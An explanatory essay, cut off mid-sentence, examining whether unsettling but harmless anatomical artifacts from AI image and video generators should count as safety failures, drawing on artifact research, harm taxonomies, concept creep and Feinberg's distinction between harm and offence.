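# Should Disturbing but Harmless AI Outputs Count as Safety Failures?

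## Malformed AI outputs and what it means to count them as safety failures

Generative AI systems turn written prompts into pictures, video clips or voice recordings. The results sometimes contain artifacts, which are flaws that nobody requested, such as a fused hand or a melting face. A malformed output is one whose artifacts distort a body, face, animal, object or voice. Many are merely ugly or funny, but some unsettle people even though they injure, defame and deceive no one. AI safety testers work from lists of harms, and they have not agreed on whether such outputs belong on those lists.

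A typical case comes from a test of AI-generated dance videos that The Markup, a US newsroom that covers technology, ran late in 2025. It gave nine prompts to four commercial video generators: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3. *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) prints the prompts in full, and they are innocuous. One describes a teacher doing the chicken dance in a school gym, and another describes someone in pajamas dancing in a bedroom. The choreographer Emma Andre watched the results for a companion article, *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026), and noticed a clip in which the dancer's head is briefly on backwards. In other clips, limbs liquefy and then form again.

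The backwards head is a problem because of its effect on viewers, who would find it creepy. The clip also did not match its prompt, but none of the 36 clips showed the Macarena that the reporters had requested, and bad footwork is neither creepy nor a safety failure. The dancer does not exist, so the clip neither hurt nor defamed her, and the reporters knew where it came from, so it did not deceive them.

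The usual word for this effect is uncanniness, the eerie, creepy or strange feeling that something almost normal evokes. The word goes back to the "uncanny valley". Ramaswamy and Chockler explain in *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces* that this term originally meant the discomfort of meeting a robot that is extremely lifelike but recognizably not human. Uncanniness and artifacts often occur together, but a garbled shop sign is an artifact that isn't creepy, and a synthetic face can seem off to people even when it has no visible fault.

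The severity of the distress also matters. Transient distress is fear, disgust or unease that fades without lasting effect on health or functioning. Psychological injury is distress severe or lasting enough to impair health or functioning. In December 2024, a Sora clip of a gymnast whose limbs warp and whose head seems to come off drew more than 1.7 million views. Digital Camera World's *Horrifying yet hilarious viral gymnastics video* (2024) described it as a mix of horror and hilarity. That sounds like transient distress at most. This reaction also comes from people who chose to watch and share the clip, so it is weak evidence about anyone else.

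### Why generators produce artifacts

Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. In training, the developer adds random noise to a huge number of pictures and adjusts a neural network until it predicts that noise well. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The network holds only statistical regularities about how the parts of pictures tend to go together, so no step uses a skeleton or a rule that hands have five fingers.

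*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) explains how this can produce the wrong number of limbs, using small models and thumbnail pictures of clothing. Late in the noise removal, each spot in the picture depends only on a neighbourhood less than about five pixels across. One region can therefore develop into a sleeve or a trouser leg regardless of how many the rest of the picture already has. The theory reproduced the trained models' faulty pictures case by case, which is good evidence for the mechanism in those models. Commercial generators are far larger and often built differently, so the mechanism is probably only part of the explanation for their errors.

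Bad training pictures don't fully explain malformed outputs either. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes a model trained on high-quality photographs of real hands opening and closing against a white background. It still generated hands with extra or missing fingers. The paper attributes this to the model blending distinct kinds of training examples, which produces something in between that the data never contained.

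Hands are also hard to generate because they hold things and overlap with other parts of the body, as *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025) points out. A model therefore rarely sees an unobstructed hand in training, and must then draw hands that overlap with other things. Hand faults were the most common label in all five collections of flawed images that *ArtifactLens* (2026) compared. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), a developer's report on its own video model, attributes the model's distorted hands to a small training set of under ten million clips, with too few close-ups of hands and too little fast movement.

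A generated video can be malformed even when every frame looks fine on its own, as when an arm slowly grows longer over the clip. Many video generators began as image models to which developers added layers for motion, as Pang, Xiong and colleagues describe in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024). *HumanScore* (2026), a test of thirteen video generators, therefore also checks for errors across frames, such as bones that change length and joints that move faster than human joints can. Scores fell as the requested movements got harder.

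### How common they are in 2026

There is no single rate, because the figure depends heavily on the prompts and on how fussy the judge is.

*When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a demanding test of still images. Twenty-nine people inspected 600 images from Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX, and the study kept the answers of the 23 who proved reliable. About half of the images showed people or hands. Only 18 of those, roughly 6 percent, passed as free of defects with most viewers, compared with 136 of the images of objects and scenes. The prompts deliberately included several people or things interacting, and viewers could mark an image down merely for looking like computer graphics, so the 6 percent figure does not show how often ordinary users get malformed people.

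*Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient standard, instructing an automated judge to flag only distortions that were physically impossible and immediately visible. On 500 difficult prompts, FLUX.1-dev failed 41.7 percent of the time and the older SDXL 87.3 percent. Human raters found slightly higher failure rates for both. On a separate set of prompts about acrobatics, dance, costume and drama, FLUX.1-dev's failure rate was 22.3 percent. Neither model is current, so these rates are probably higher than those of the best generators of late 2026.

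Estimates for video vary even more. In *PhyMotion* (2026), an automated judge flagged severe anatomical distortion in 2.7 percent of 3,000 generated videos. The Markup found faults in 11 of its 36 clips, nearly a third, though its count includes sudden changes in clothing or hair. Its reporters noted that faults had become rarer and harder to spot since their first tests in late 2024. One folklórico dancer who reviewed the clips said she had to stop to catch the imperfections and might have scrolled past them in a feed.

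A reasonable guess is that severe malformation now affects a few percent of generated videos of people, and a good deal more of those in which bodies tumble or touch. At the 2.7 percent rate, a service that generates a million videos of people would produce 27,000 badly distorted ones.

### Four things the word "disturbing" runs together

Arguments about disturbing output often go wrong because the word covers artifacts along with three other things.

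One of these is requested horror, meaning frightening or grotesque content that the user asked for, such as a melting zombie for a Halloween poster. It may look exactly like an artifact. *CoVEBench* (2026), a test of video-editing models, gives the judge the editing prompt along with the video and instructs it not to count distortion or morphing that the prompt explicitly calls for. Whether a picture contains an artifact therefore depends partly on the request, so a filter that receives only the picture cannot determine it.

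Depictions of real violence or abuse differ from malformed outputs because the objection to them concerns the people shown, or people someone might use the material to threaten, and would apply even if the picture were technically flawless. Hostile or threatening text, such as a chatbot message urging a user to commit suicide, differs because it has a meaning and an addressee, which an image of a fused hand lacks.

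The boundaries are sometimes unclear. A limb that a generator has failed to attach can look like a severed one. Viewers may also judge a picture by how it looks and discount the prompt behind it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an image made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping". Annotators, the people researchers recruit to label such material, chose "violent" as the reason for harm 28 times and "not harmful" four times.

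Counting accidental distortions together with requested gore makes the evidence harder to interpret. Pang and colleagues built a collection of unsafe generated videos that includes a "Distorted/Weird" category. Their prompts came from the anonymous forum 4chan and from Lexica, a prompt-sharing site, and earlier researchers had gathered them because they tended to yield unsafe images. A video in the distorted category might be an accident or a faithful rendering of something gruesome. The totals do not separate the two, so they are little help in judging what happens when someone makes a harmless request, such as for a chicken dance.

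### Harm taxonomies and the violation rate

A harm taxonomy is a structured list of the kinds of harm that people test for or moderate in an AI system. Typical entries are sexual content, violence, bias and misinformation. Benchmark authors use taxonomies to choose test prompts and score the results. Developers use them to train filters and decide whether a model is fit for release, and moderators use them to decide what to remove from a platform. Regulators have their own lists in statutes and codes, which carry penalties.

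Wang and colleagues write that annotators usually sort outputs into categories the developer has fixed in advance, and that the only verdicts are often "safe" and "unsafe". With only those two verdicts, a backwards head and a realistic beheading each count as one unsafe output, provided that both fit a category.

The total usually appears as a violation rate, the share of tested outputs that fall into any category of the taxonomy. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 images:

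- 20 are sexual, violent or hateful, so the violation rate is 20 / 1,000 = 2 percent.
- The tester adds a category for disturbing distortion, which catches 60 more, and the rate becomes 80 / 1,000 = 8 percent.

The model is the same in both lines.

### Three candidate answers

The simplest proposal is to count malformed outputs as unsafe and give them their own category. Pang and colleagues did this after grouping their videos by theme and asking 403 online participants to label them. "Distorted/Weird" was the largest category, with 590 videos, compared with 579 for "Terrifying" and 204 for "Violent/Bloody". This approach is appealing because people who viewed these videos called them unsafe, and leaving them out of a taxonomy would disregard that judgment. Critics can reply that this is concept creep, the gradual stretching of harm to cover milder cases.

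If malformed outputs counted as safety failures, a developer that caps its violation rate might have to hold back a model because it draws malformed hands. A viral clip of a headless gymnast would go into the incident log alongside real abuse. The developer would also need a filter that recognizes malformed output, and such filters were poor in mid-2026. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that can interpret images. The most sensitive, Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught 99 percent of the images with a conspicuous artifact but also flagged about half of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged none of the real photographs but missed more than half of the artifacts. Newer models may do better, but a filter that performed like Gemini 3.1 Pro would block many harmless pictures.

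Most engineers already treat a malformed output as a quality defect rather than a safety failure, usually without arguing for it. In a standard grading prompt, reproduced in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), the judge is a "quality assessor" who scores distorted faces and fingers on the same ten-point scale as blurriness. For *SynthForensics* (2026), a collection of synthetic videos of people, five reviewers looked for malformed limbs and "melting" skin, and a video was regenerated if even one of them objected. Stability AI also publicly treated malformed outputs as a quality problem. According to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024), after Stable Diffusion 3 Medium became notorious in 2024 for mangling women lying on grass, the company conceded that the release "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations".

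On this view, artifacts affect a release decision much as speed and price do. The remedy is better training or generating the picture again, and complaints are treated as bug reports. The meaning of the safety score doesn't change. But quality scores can miss these faults. *HuM-Eval* (2026) describes a video of a man with an extra arm in a kitchen. Two established automatic measures gave it 96.77 and a perfect 1.00, apparently because the lighting and textures were so realistic. An average score can also hide a rare horrible clip among thousands of good ones.

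The remaining answer is to count malformed outputs only for certain audiences and above a certain severity. A backwards head would be a defect in a professional's editing software but might be a safety failure in an app for toddlers. Reports of distorted videos reaching children are much of the reason for this answer. A developer could then release a model for adults but keep it out of a children's product, use a strict filter only for audiences that need it, and file an incident report only when the output reached a protected group or there was some sign of psychological injury.

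This is more work than either alternative, since someone has to know who is watching and set the threshold. Existing severity scales are not much help with the threshold. *CogOmniControl* (2026), for instance, grades videos from 5 for no artifacts down to 0 for "Total Collapse", where heads and limbs multiply and faces are unrecognizable. This scale measures how badly the picture has failed rather than how upset viewers are, and a completely garbled video may well disturb people less than a nearly perfect face with something wrong about the eyes.

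## Arguments over what safety and harm should include

Whether a backwards head counts as a safety failure depends on what "safety" means. Long before image generators existed, engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power had agreed that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) applies nearly the same definition to AI, describing safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

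Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Engineers can rarely reduce risk to zero, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Habli regards this as a social decision rather than a technical one, because it depends on who bears the risk and what else is at stake.

Habli also classes unintended harm as a safety matter and malicious harm as a security matter. The lack of intent behind a generated backwards head is therefore no reason to leave it out, since brake failures are unintended too.

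The traditional list of harms is a bigger obstacle to counting disturbing outputs as safety failures. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the list as covering damage to human health, property and the environment. Under health, engineers worried mostly about death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. They also studied milder mental effects such as overload, but often because an overloaded pilot reacts late. On this list, a picture that makes someone shudder could not make a generator unsafe unless it also caused psychological injury.

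### Concept creep

The list has grown since. Fearnley and Habli explain the growth with "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way harm-related concepts come to cover more and more. His examples included abuse, trauma, addiction and bullying.

In the 1970s, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. The concept then crept vertically to milder cases, so that a single act, an unintended act or an act aimed at an equal could count. It also crept horizontally to new kinds of cases, such as bullying among adults at work, shunning and online abuse.

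Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept of AI safety has crept in two directions. Horizontally, it has come to include systemic injustices, such as biased hiring software and damage to democracy, and the risk that a future AI might wipe out humanity. Vertically, the bar for harm to health has dropped from trauma towards general emotional wellbeing. As evidence, they cite researchers who want mental-health benchmarks for chatbots, and work that ties safety to social media feeds that expose people to distressing content.

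Fearnley and Habli do not include malformed images among their examples. A safety category for such images would mainly be vertical creep, because it would lower the amount of distress needed to count as harm. It would arguably lower it further than anything they describe, because their vertical cases involve anxiety, depression or compulsive use, while most people who see an image of a fused hand soon forget it.

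They also notice that much of the pressure to lower the threshold for harm comes from concern for groups who are more easily hurt. Older safety work has long had separate standards for toys, which is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to count malformed outputs as safety failures only when the audience is young children.

Fearnley and Habli name two benefits of creep. First, a longer list of harms prompts developers to look for problems they would otherwise have missed, and to consider how these interact. Second, creep improves safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" could mean many things, a developer has to spell out which harms the case covers and for whom. The safety case for a children's video app, for example, might have to explain what the developer did about distorted characters and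 why the remaining risk is tolerable, which would be useful whether or not the distortions are called safety failures.

The problems they describe are infighting, overload and vagueness. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and layoffs. Both complaints are mainly about horizontal creep, so they apply only loosely to disturbing pictures.

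Another cost they mention, "safetywashing", applies much more directly. It means passing off general improvements in a model as improvements in safety. Artifacts tend to become rarer as generators get better, so a developer that counted them as safety failures could present an ordinary upgrade as safety progress, even if the new model produced abusive material just as readily.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the concept creep has been progress or regress. This is reasonable, since showing that a concept has widened doesn't show that it should have stayed narrow. Few people would want to exclude online abuse from "bullying" just because the word once referred to behavior in playgrounds. The label "concept creep" correctly describes the change that a malformed-output category would make, but someone who objects to the category still has to show that it does more harm than good.

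### Can "acceptable risk" do the filtering?

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper by a York group that includes both Fearnley and Habli, argues that AI safety should cover psychological harm but not systemic harm. In Haslam's terms, the group welcomes much of the vertical creep and resists much of the horizontal. They argue that damage to democracy is too diffuse and slow for the usual methods of risk assessment, whereas psychologists already have ways to measure distress. They also cite social media laws that count psychological harm, though they note that many of these don't define it. The paper dates from January 2025, and its repository lists it as a preprint. No journal version seems to have followed.

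Their very broad definition of psychological harm covers emotional or mental suffering or distress, including temporary reactions such as frustration, sadness and anger, so a shudder at a melting face would easily count. They deliberately set a low threshold because they think requiring something like a psychiatric diagnosis would disconnect the concept from what users experience.

They argue that this doesn't make every upsetting system unsafe, because a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable. The definition covers almost everything, and the risk assessment is supposed to exclude what doesn't matter.

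To show how such an assessment might work, they use bow-tie analysis, which gets its name from the shape of the diagram. The analyst puts an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event. Reactive controls, which limit the damage afterwards, go between the event and the consequences. Their example is a chatbot that produces toxic content, and the same steps carry over to a malformed image without much trouble:

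| Part of the diagram | Toxic chatbot reply, from Fearnley and colleagues | Malformed image |
|---|---|---|
| Undesired event | Chatbot produces toxic content | Viewer sees a distorted body that nobody requested |
| Cause | Too little monitoring by developers | Too few hands in the training data; no check before display |
| Preventive control | More adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) | Better training data; a detector that triggers a second attempt |
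| Consequence | Major or minor psychological harm | Amusement, brief disgust, a frightened child, possibly lasting injury |
| Reactive control | Limits on how much a user can interact | A skip button; a way to report the clip |

More elaborate versions add escalation factors, conditions that make the controls fail. For a malformed image, these might include a detector that misses half the artifacts or an autoplay feature that shows a child the clip before an adult has seen it.

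The exercise is useful because it gives a developer specific things to do, but the diagram doesn't show how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. Consider a service that generates a million videos of people, 27,000 of them badly distorted, as in the estimate based on *PhyMotion*. Suppose, for illustration, that each distorted video has one viewer, that a tenth of these viewers (2,700 people) feel a moment's disgust, and that one person suffers a psychological injury. The moments of disgust make up most of the total harm if the injury is as bad as 100 of them, but less than 3% if it is as bad as 100,000.

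The definition of risk doesn't establish how many brief moments of unease equal one trauma, and some people would deny that any number could. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that there is no universal standard of acceptable risk, and that industries rely on value judgments informed by established good practice. Carmakers have decades of such practice to draw on, but little exists for disturbing AI-generated images.

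Even so, the test seems to sort the easy cases correctly. Artifacts are fairly likely in a professional's editing software, but they do almost no harm and the tool is valuable to the user, so the risk is acceptable. With an app that autoplays generated cartoons to toddlers, the harm might be worse, the viewers can't judge it for themselves, and other cartoons are available. A cautious developer could reasonably call that risk unacceptable until it knew more.

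The broad definition causes problems when it is used without the risk assessment. If frustration is psychological harm, then so is the effect of a slow download or a confusing menu, and the word "harm" no longer excludes much. Trivial cases can then be ruled out only by judging what is acceptable. People assessing the risks of a particular product can make that judgment if they know the audience and are willing to set a threshold. Calculating a violation rate involves no such judgment, so if the York group's definition were used as a category, every creepy hand would count as a violation.

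They could object to this use because they hold that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, and that calling a data set safe means nothing unless we know how people will use it. The same presumably applies to calling a picture unsafe.

### Feinberg's distinction between harm and offence

Philosophers of law already have a category for experiences that are unpleasant but do no injury. Feinberg (1988) calls them offence in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, whose volume *Offense to Others* first appeared in 1985. His term is much broader than the everyday one, which usually refers to feeling insulted. His list of offended states, reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare study questions, includes disgust, shocked sensibilities, frustration and certain kinds of fear.

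Feinberg defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. As Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Feinberg doesn't think people have an interest simply in not being offended, so offence alone is not harm. Simpson finds this position peculiar at first sight, but thinks offence is distinctive in at least one way, since a person can be harmed without knowing it but must feel offended to be offended. Feinberg counts frustration as an offended state, while Fearnley and colleagues count it as a harm. Much of the disagreement about malformed outputs is over whether the revulsion they cause is offence or harm.

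Feinberg thought offence should be taken seriously. He compared it to a nuisance such as a foul smell, which does no injury but makes it hard to get on with anything else. He imagined a passenger on a bus, on her way to an important appointment, while people near her eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. She can't ignore them or easily leave. Feinberg concluded that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a criminal ban, if the ban would probably work and nothing milder would. Other considerations can outweigh that reason, and he proposed several tests for deciding when they do.

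The tests are about how much weight an unpleasant experience deserves. A developer faces the same question when choosing what to put in its harm taxonomy, even though nobody proposes jailing anyone over an output such as a melting face.

Feinberg judges the seriousness of an offence partly by how intense it is and how many people feel it. *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) quotes him supporting a ban when "virtually everyone" would predictably take very real and intense offence at something with hardly any value of its own. Most AI artifacts fall far short of this. The AI-generated gymnast whose head seemed to come off drew laughter as well as horror, and the folklórico dancer who reviewed The Markup's clips had to stop to notice the faults. A few artifacts might meet the test, such as a realistic infant with its face torn open, but a category that included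 every fused hand would consist mostly of artifacts that don't.

**Avoidability.** An offence counts for less if people can easily avoid it. Feinberg's example is pornography in an adult cinema, which people see only if they go there. A user who sees a disturbing artifact can close the window in a second, unlike the passenger in Feinberg's bus example. But she can't avoid the first look, because she doesn't know that a chicken dance video will include a backwards head until she sees it. A warning label would have to go on every output, since any of them could contain an artifact. Being able to close the window therefore shortens the offence but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't help viewers who can't or won't look away, such as a small child with an autoplaying tablet.

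Offence that people seek out also counts for little. In a lecture published as *The Idea of the Obscene* (1980), Feinberg recalled that thousands of New Yorkers queued for hours in 1974 to see *The Exorcist*, and that dozens of them vomited or fainted during it. They had chosen to be frightened, much like someone who requests a melting zombie. Someone who requests a chicken dance and gets something disturbing has made no such choice. Consent is the test that most favours counting artifacts as safety failures. It makes an unrequested picture more objectionable than an identical one that was requested, even if the requested one came from a more gruesome prompt. A category based on appearance alone would treat the two the same. Regular users of a generator know that it makes mistakes, so in that sense they accept some risk, but a stranger who sees the clip in a feed has not accepted any.

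**Unusual sensitivity.** For Feinberg, calling something disgusting ordinarily implies that it would disgust a typical person. If boiled potatoes disgust him, he has to admit that they are not disgusting in this sense. By this standard, an adult who can't bear to see a sixth finger in a picture has a real problem, but their reaction is weak evidence that the picture is disgusting. The standard looks less reasonable when a whole group is more sensitive. *Offensive Conduct*, a critique of Feinberg's approach, objects that the legal idea of a standard person neglects people with natural vulnerabilities, and argues that the law should routinely consider protecting them. Young children are the obvious example. A three-year-old's fear may be typical for that age, and a product made for three-year-olds should be judged by how they typically react.

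Feinberg would also weigh the value of the offending conduct. An artifact has no value because nobody wants it, but the generator does, and a filter that also blocked many good pictures would reduce that value.

These tests suggest that most malformed outputs are minor offences, and that the exceptions depend heavily on who sees them. Feinberg's critics would give malformed outputs even less weight. Simester and von Hirsch argue that an offence requires a wrong as well as displeasure. If a stranger's fluorescent orange tie annoys you, he hasn't wronged you, because strangers have no general duty to spare your aesthetic feelings. An insult does wrong you, because it treats you with contempt. A fused hand in an AI-generated picture seems much more like the tie. The best candidate for a wrong would be a company's decision to show such pictures to small children after learning that the pictures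 frightened them, and the complaint would then be about the company's carelessness.

Simpson also distinguishes "raw" offence, the immediate flinch, from "processed" offence, which remains when someone broods on what happened. This helps to explain why accidents bother people less. A woman who unexpectedly sees a man's genitals may flinch equally at a flasher and at an athlete whose shorts have split, but she is far more likely to brood on the flasher. A malformed face can produce the flinch, but there is little to brood on once the viewer learns that a program drew it badly. There is much more to brood on in a chatbot message urging someone to die, even though a program produced that too.

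Simpson mainly worries that regulating offence teaches people to take more offence. By the same reasoning, officially labelling malformed pictures "unsafe" might make viewers find them more upsetting. This is only a conjecture, and Simpson was writing about law and religious controversy, but advocates of a new category rarely have to consider this possible drawback.

### Two arguments for counting malformed outputs

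None of this fully answers people who think the contrast between quality and safety is a mistake. Their best argument is in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which says that people working on AI ethics and policy usually assume the products work, and ask only whether they might be misused or unfair. Many products don't work, and people get hurt as a result. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

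Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from a public database of over 800 AI controversies. In each case, dating from 2012 to 2021, a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading claims about what a product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces most of this classification and counts products that don't work among the sources of risk.

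One of the engineering failures closely resembles the problem of artifacts. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that owners could silence by waving at it, because other movements could also switch it off. Perfect gesture detection was impossible, so Raji and colleagues blame the lack of any safeguard for the inevitable mistakes. Suppose the developer of a children's video generator knows that a few percent of clips will be malformed but releases it with no check on them. An advocate of counting such clips as safety failures can argue that the developer is likewise at fault for omitting a safeguard, and that calling the clips a mere quality defect is a poor excuse.

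This refutes the crude version of the quality view, which holds that a defect is by definition not a safety matter, but it doesn't show that malformed pictures are a safety matter. The Nest alarm was dangerous because carbon monoxide kills people. MIDAS was harmful because the state acted on its output and took people's money. In cases like these, the victim suffers a loss whether or not the malfunction upsets them. A picture of a backwards head usually causes no loss beyond the viewer's reaction, so that reaction would have to be the harm, and whether it counts as harm is the point in dispute. The 283 cases can't help settle this either, because Raji and colleagues selected them for having led to reported harm. They show that malfunctions can be harmful, but not how many are.

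Several of the remedies that Raji and colleagues discuss come from consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, if they can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. These conditions are close to Feinberg's tests of seriousness, avoidability and value. The commission can also act against misleading claims, so a company that advertised flawless human figures and delivered distorted ones might face action even if nobody classed the malfunction as a safety failure.

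The other argument starts from the purpose of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the Safety Conception, which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, with no minimum severity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the views that the field is only about catastrophes and that it is a branch of engineering with engineering's methods. They argue that either restriction would exclude useful work for no good reason, leave more harm in the world, and hide connections between problems. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to separate fields.

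Someone who wants malformed outputs counted as safety failures could similarly argue that a detector able to tell a severed limb from a badly drawn one would be useful for both moderating violence and catching artifacts. And if mild harms are harms, excluding them from the taxonomy looks like drawing the kind of arbitrary line that Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose.

One weakness in the argument is that the Safety Conception is about which research belongs to a field. It doesn't follow that every output the research tries to prevent should count toward a violation rate. A team could study uncanny faces as part of AI safety and still report them separately from sexual abuse material.

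The Safety Conception also presupposes that the outcome is harmful. *What Is AI Safety?* states this in a footnote and adds that work challenging such assumptions often falls outside AI safety. The conception therefore can't be used to establish that a shudder is a harm. Someone who agrees with Feinberg could accept it in full and still exclude most artifacts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that it makes everything a safety issue. They exclude work on political legitimacy, for instance, unless it aims to reduce harm. Work that only makes pictures look better would presumably be excluded too.

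If transient distress does count as harm, it still has to be weighed against other harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to rank projects purely by how much harm they can expect to prevent, and explicitly put catastrophic risks first if that is where researchers can do the most good. Under that rule, malformed outputs would compete for attention with fraud, harassment and other harms from AI systems. A company with only one engineer to spare would probably not assign her to fix malformed hands, unless its customers were young children.

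## How harm taxonomies and developers' rules classify disturbing content

Most published safety tests for image generators have a category called "disturbing", "shocking" or something similar. The tests measure whether a generator will draw something horrible for a user who wants it. They rarely cover artifacts, such as a head generated backwards by mistake, even when the category's written definition would include them.

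### "Shocking" prompts

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and later benchmarks have borrowed from it. The paper uses a very broad definition of inappropriate content: anything that "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". A face whose eyes look wrong could easily meet this definition.

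The paper then narrows the definition to seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. It also covers only pictures of "tangible acts" of inappropriate behavior. The narrower definition excludes a picture of a three-armed woman doing the chicken dance, because she is not behaving inappropriately.

The search terms behind the "shocking" category confirm this, since none of them concerns bad anatomy. To find prompts, the researchers searched the prompt-sharing site Lexica for "shocking", "bodily fluids", "obscene gestures" and "profane subjects that may shock or disgust". These terms closely follow the content policy OpenAI had at the time for its image generator DALL-E.

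Stable Diffusion 1.4 then generated ten images for each prompt. Two automatic classifiers flagged 52 percent of the images in the shocking category, the highest share of the seven categories, compared with 39 percent overall. These figures are probably too high, since by the paper's estimate the classifiers also flag roughly 13 percent of harmless images in this category. The main classifier, Q16, is also poorly suited to finding malformed output, such as hands with six fingers, because it was trained on photographs that people in the United States had rated on a scale from immoral to praiseworthy, and such malformations are not moral faults.

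I2P gives some support for counting artifacts as safety failures, because it concerns pictures that users may not have wanted. An automatic text scorer rated only 1.5 percent of its prompts as toxic, yet many of the others produced nudity or gore. But Schramowski and colleagues treated artifacts as a matter of quality. They adjusted their method for suppressing inappropriate content to avoid introducing artifacts, and checked the results by asking people which of two pictures was "of higher quality".

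They also noticed that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different things from a generator, so their method has four levels of strength. They suggest that products for children might require the strongest. This is an early version of the view that the standard should depend on the audience, although they applied it to nudity and injuries, not to malformed bodies.

### How "disturbing" became a category

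I2P's categories and search terms closely followed OpenAI's policy for DALL-E. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) thought the field had no rigorous definition of an unsafe image, so in *Unsafe Diffusion* they tried to find categories in the pictures themselves.

Researchers switched off Stable Diffusion's safety filter and generated 12,141 images from 4,047 prompts taken from Lexica and the forum 4chan. The image classifier Q16 flagged 4,840 of the images, about 40 percent. A clustering algorithm sorted the flagged images into 16 groups by visual similarity. Two of the researchers then described the ten most typical images in each group, agreed on a set of descriptions, and reviewed all 160 images again. They identified five unsafe themes (sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political) and a sixth theme of harmless images that Q16 had flagged.

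The resulting themes are not fully independent of existing rules. The researchers found the Lexica prompts by searching for 34 keywords from the DALL-E content policy, so it is not surprising that the themes resemble that policy. They also clustered only the images that Q16 flagged, so an image of a malformed hand that Q16 did not flag could not become part of a theme.

For the main test, Qu and colleagues generated 17,208 images with four models and trained a new classifier to sort them. It judged 14.56 percent unsafe. The share it labeled "disturbing" varied by model:

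- DALL-E mini: 8.06 percent
- Stable Diffusion: 5.62 percent
- Latent Diffusion: 4.79 percent
- an unofficial replica of DALL-E 2: 3.51 percent

"Disturbing" averaged about 5.5 percent, the largest share of the five categories, and applied to more than a third of the unsafe images.

These numbers mostly reflect the prompts rather than how often the generators went wrong. To find prompts for this category, the researchers searched Lexica for "disturbing images" and picked 13 words that came up often in the results. The category is therefore based on what people type when they want a disturbing picture.

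A comparison within the study supports this reading. The researchers also generated images from 500 ordinary captions, such as one about a woman carrying a surfboard on a beach, and the classifier marked only 30 of the 6,000 results (0.5 percent) as unsafe in any category. Generators of that period drew people badly, and even SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, failed most of the difficult anatomy prompts described earlier. Many of the 6,000 images must have contained malformed people, and the classifier evidently marked nearly all of them safe. The researchers had labeled only 68 images "disturbing" for it to learn from, and in testing it missed about a fifth of unsafe images. But that error rate is too low to explain why it flagged so few of the malformed people.

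These categories are still in use. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of safety risks in newer image generators, uses the Lexica prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*.

### Definitions that could include an artifact

The two main benchmarks of 2025 kept "disturbing" as a category and divided it further. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of image generators into 44 categories under fairness, toxicity and privacy. It lists "disturbing" as one of six kinds of toxicity, along with sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence and illegal activity, and divides it into "horror" and "gross".

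Neither label mentions artifacts. Ten annotators sorted the benchmark's images by looking for unsafe content, so they could in principle have labeled an image "gross" even if it was revolting only by accident. The choice of categories is a little odd, since the benchmark includes gross images but leaves deepfakes, which can do much more harm, for future work.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, come closest to including artifacts explicitly. Their benchmark has 6,432 prompts in six categories and 14 subcategories. Its "disturbing content" category has two subcategories with importantly different definitions:

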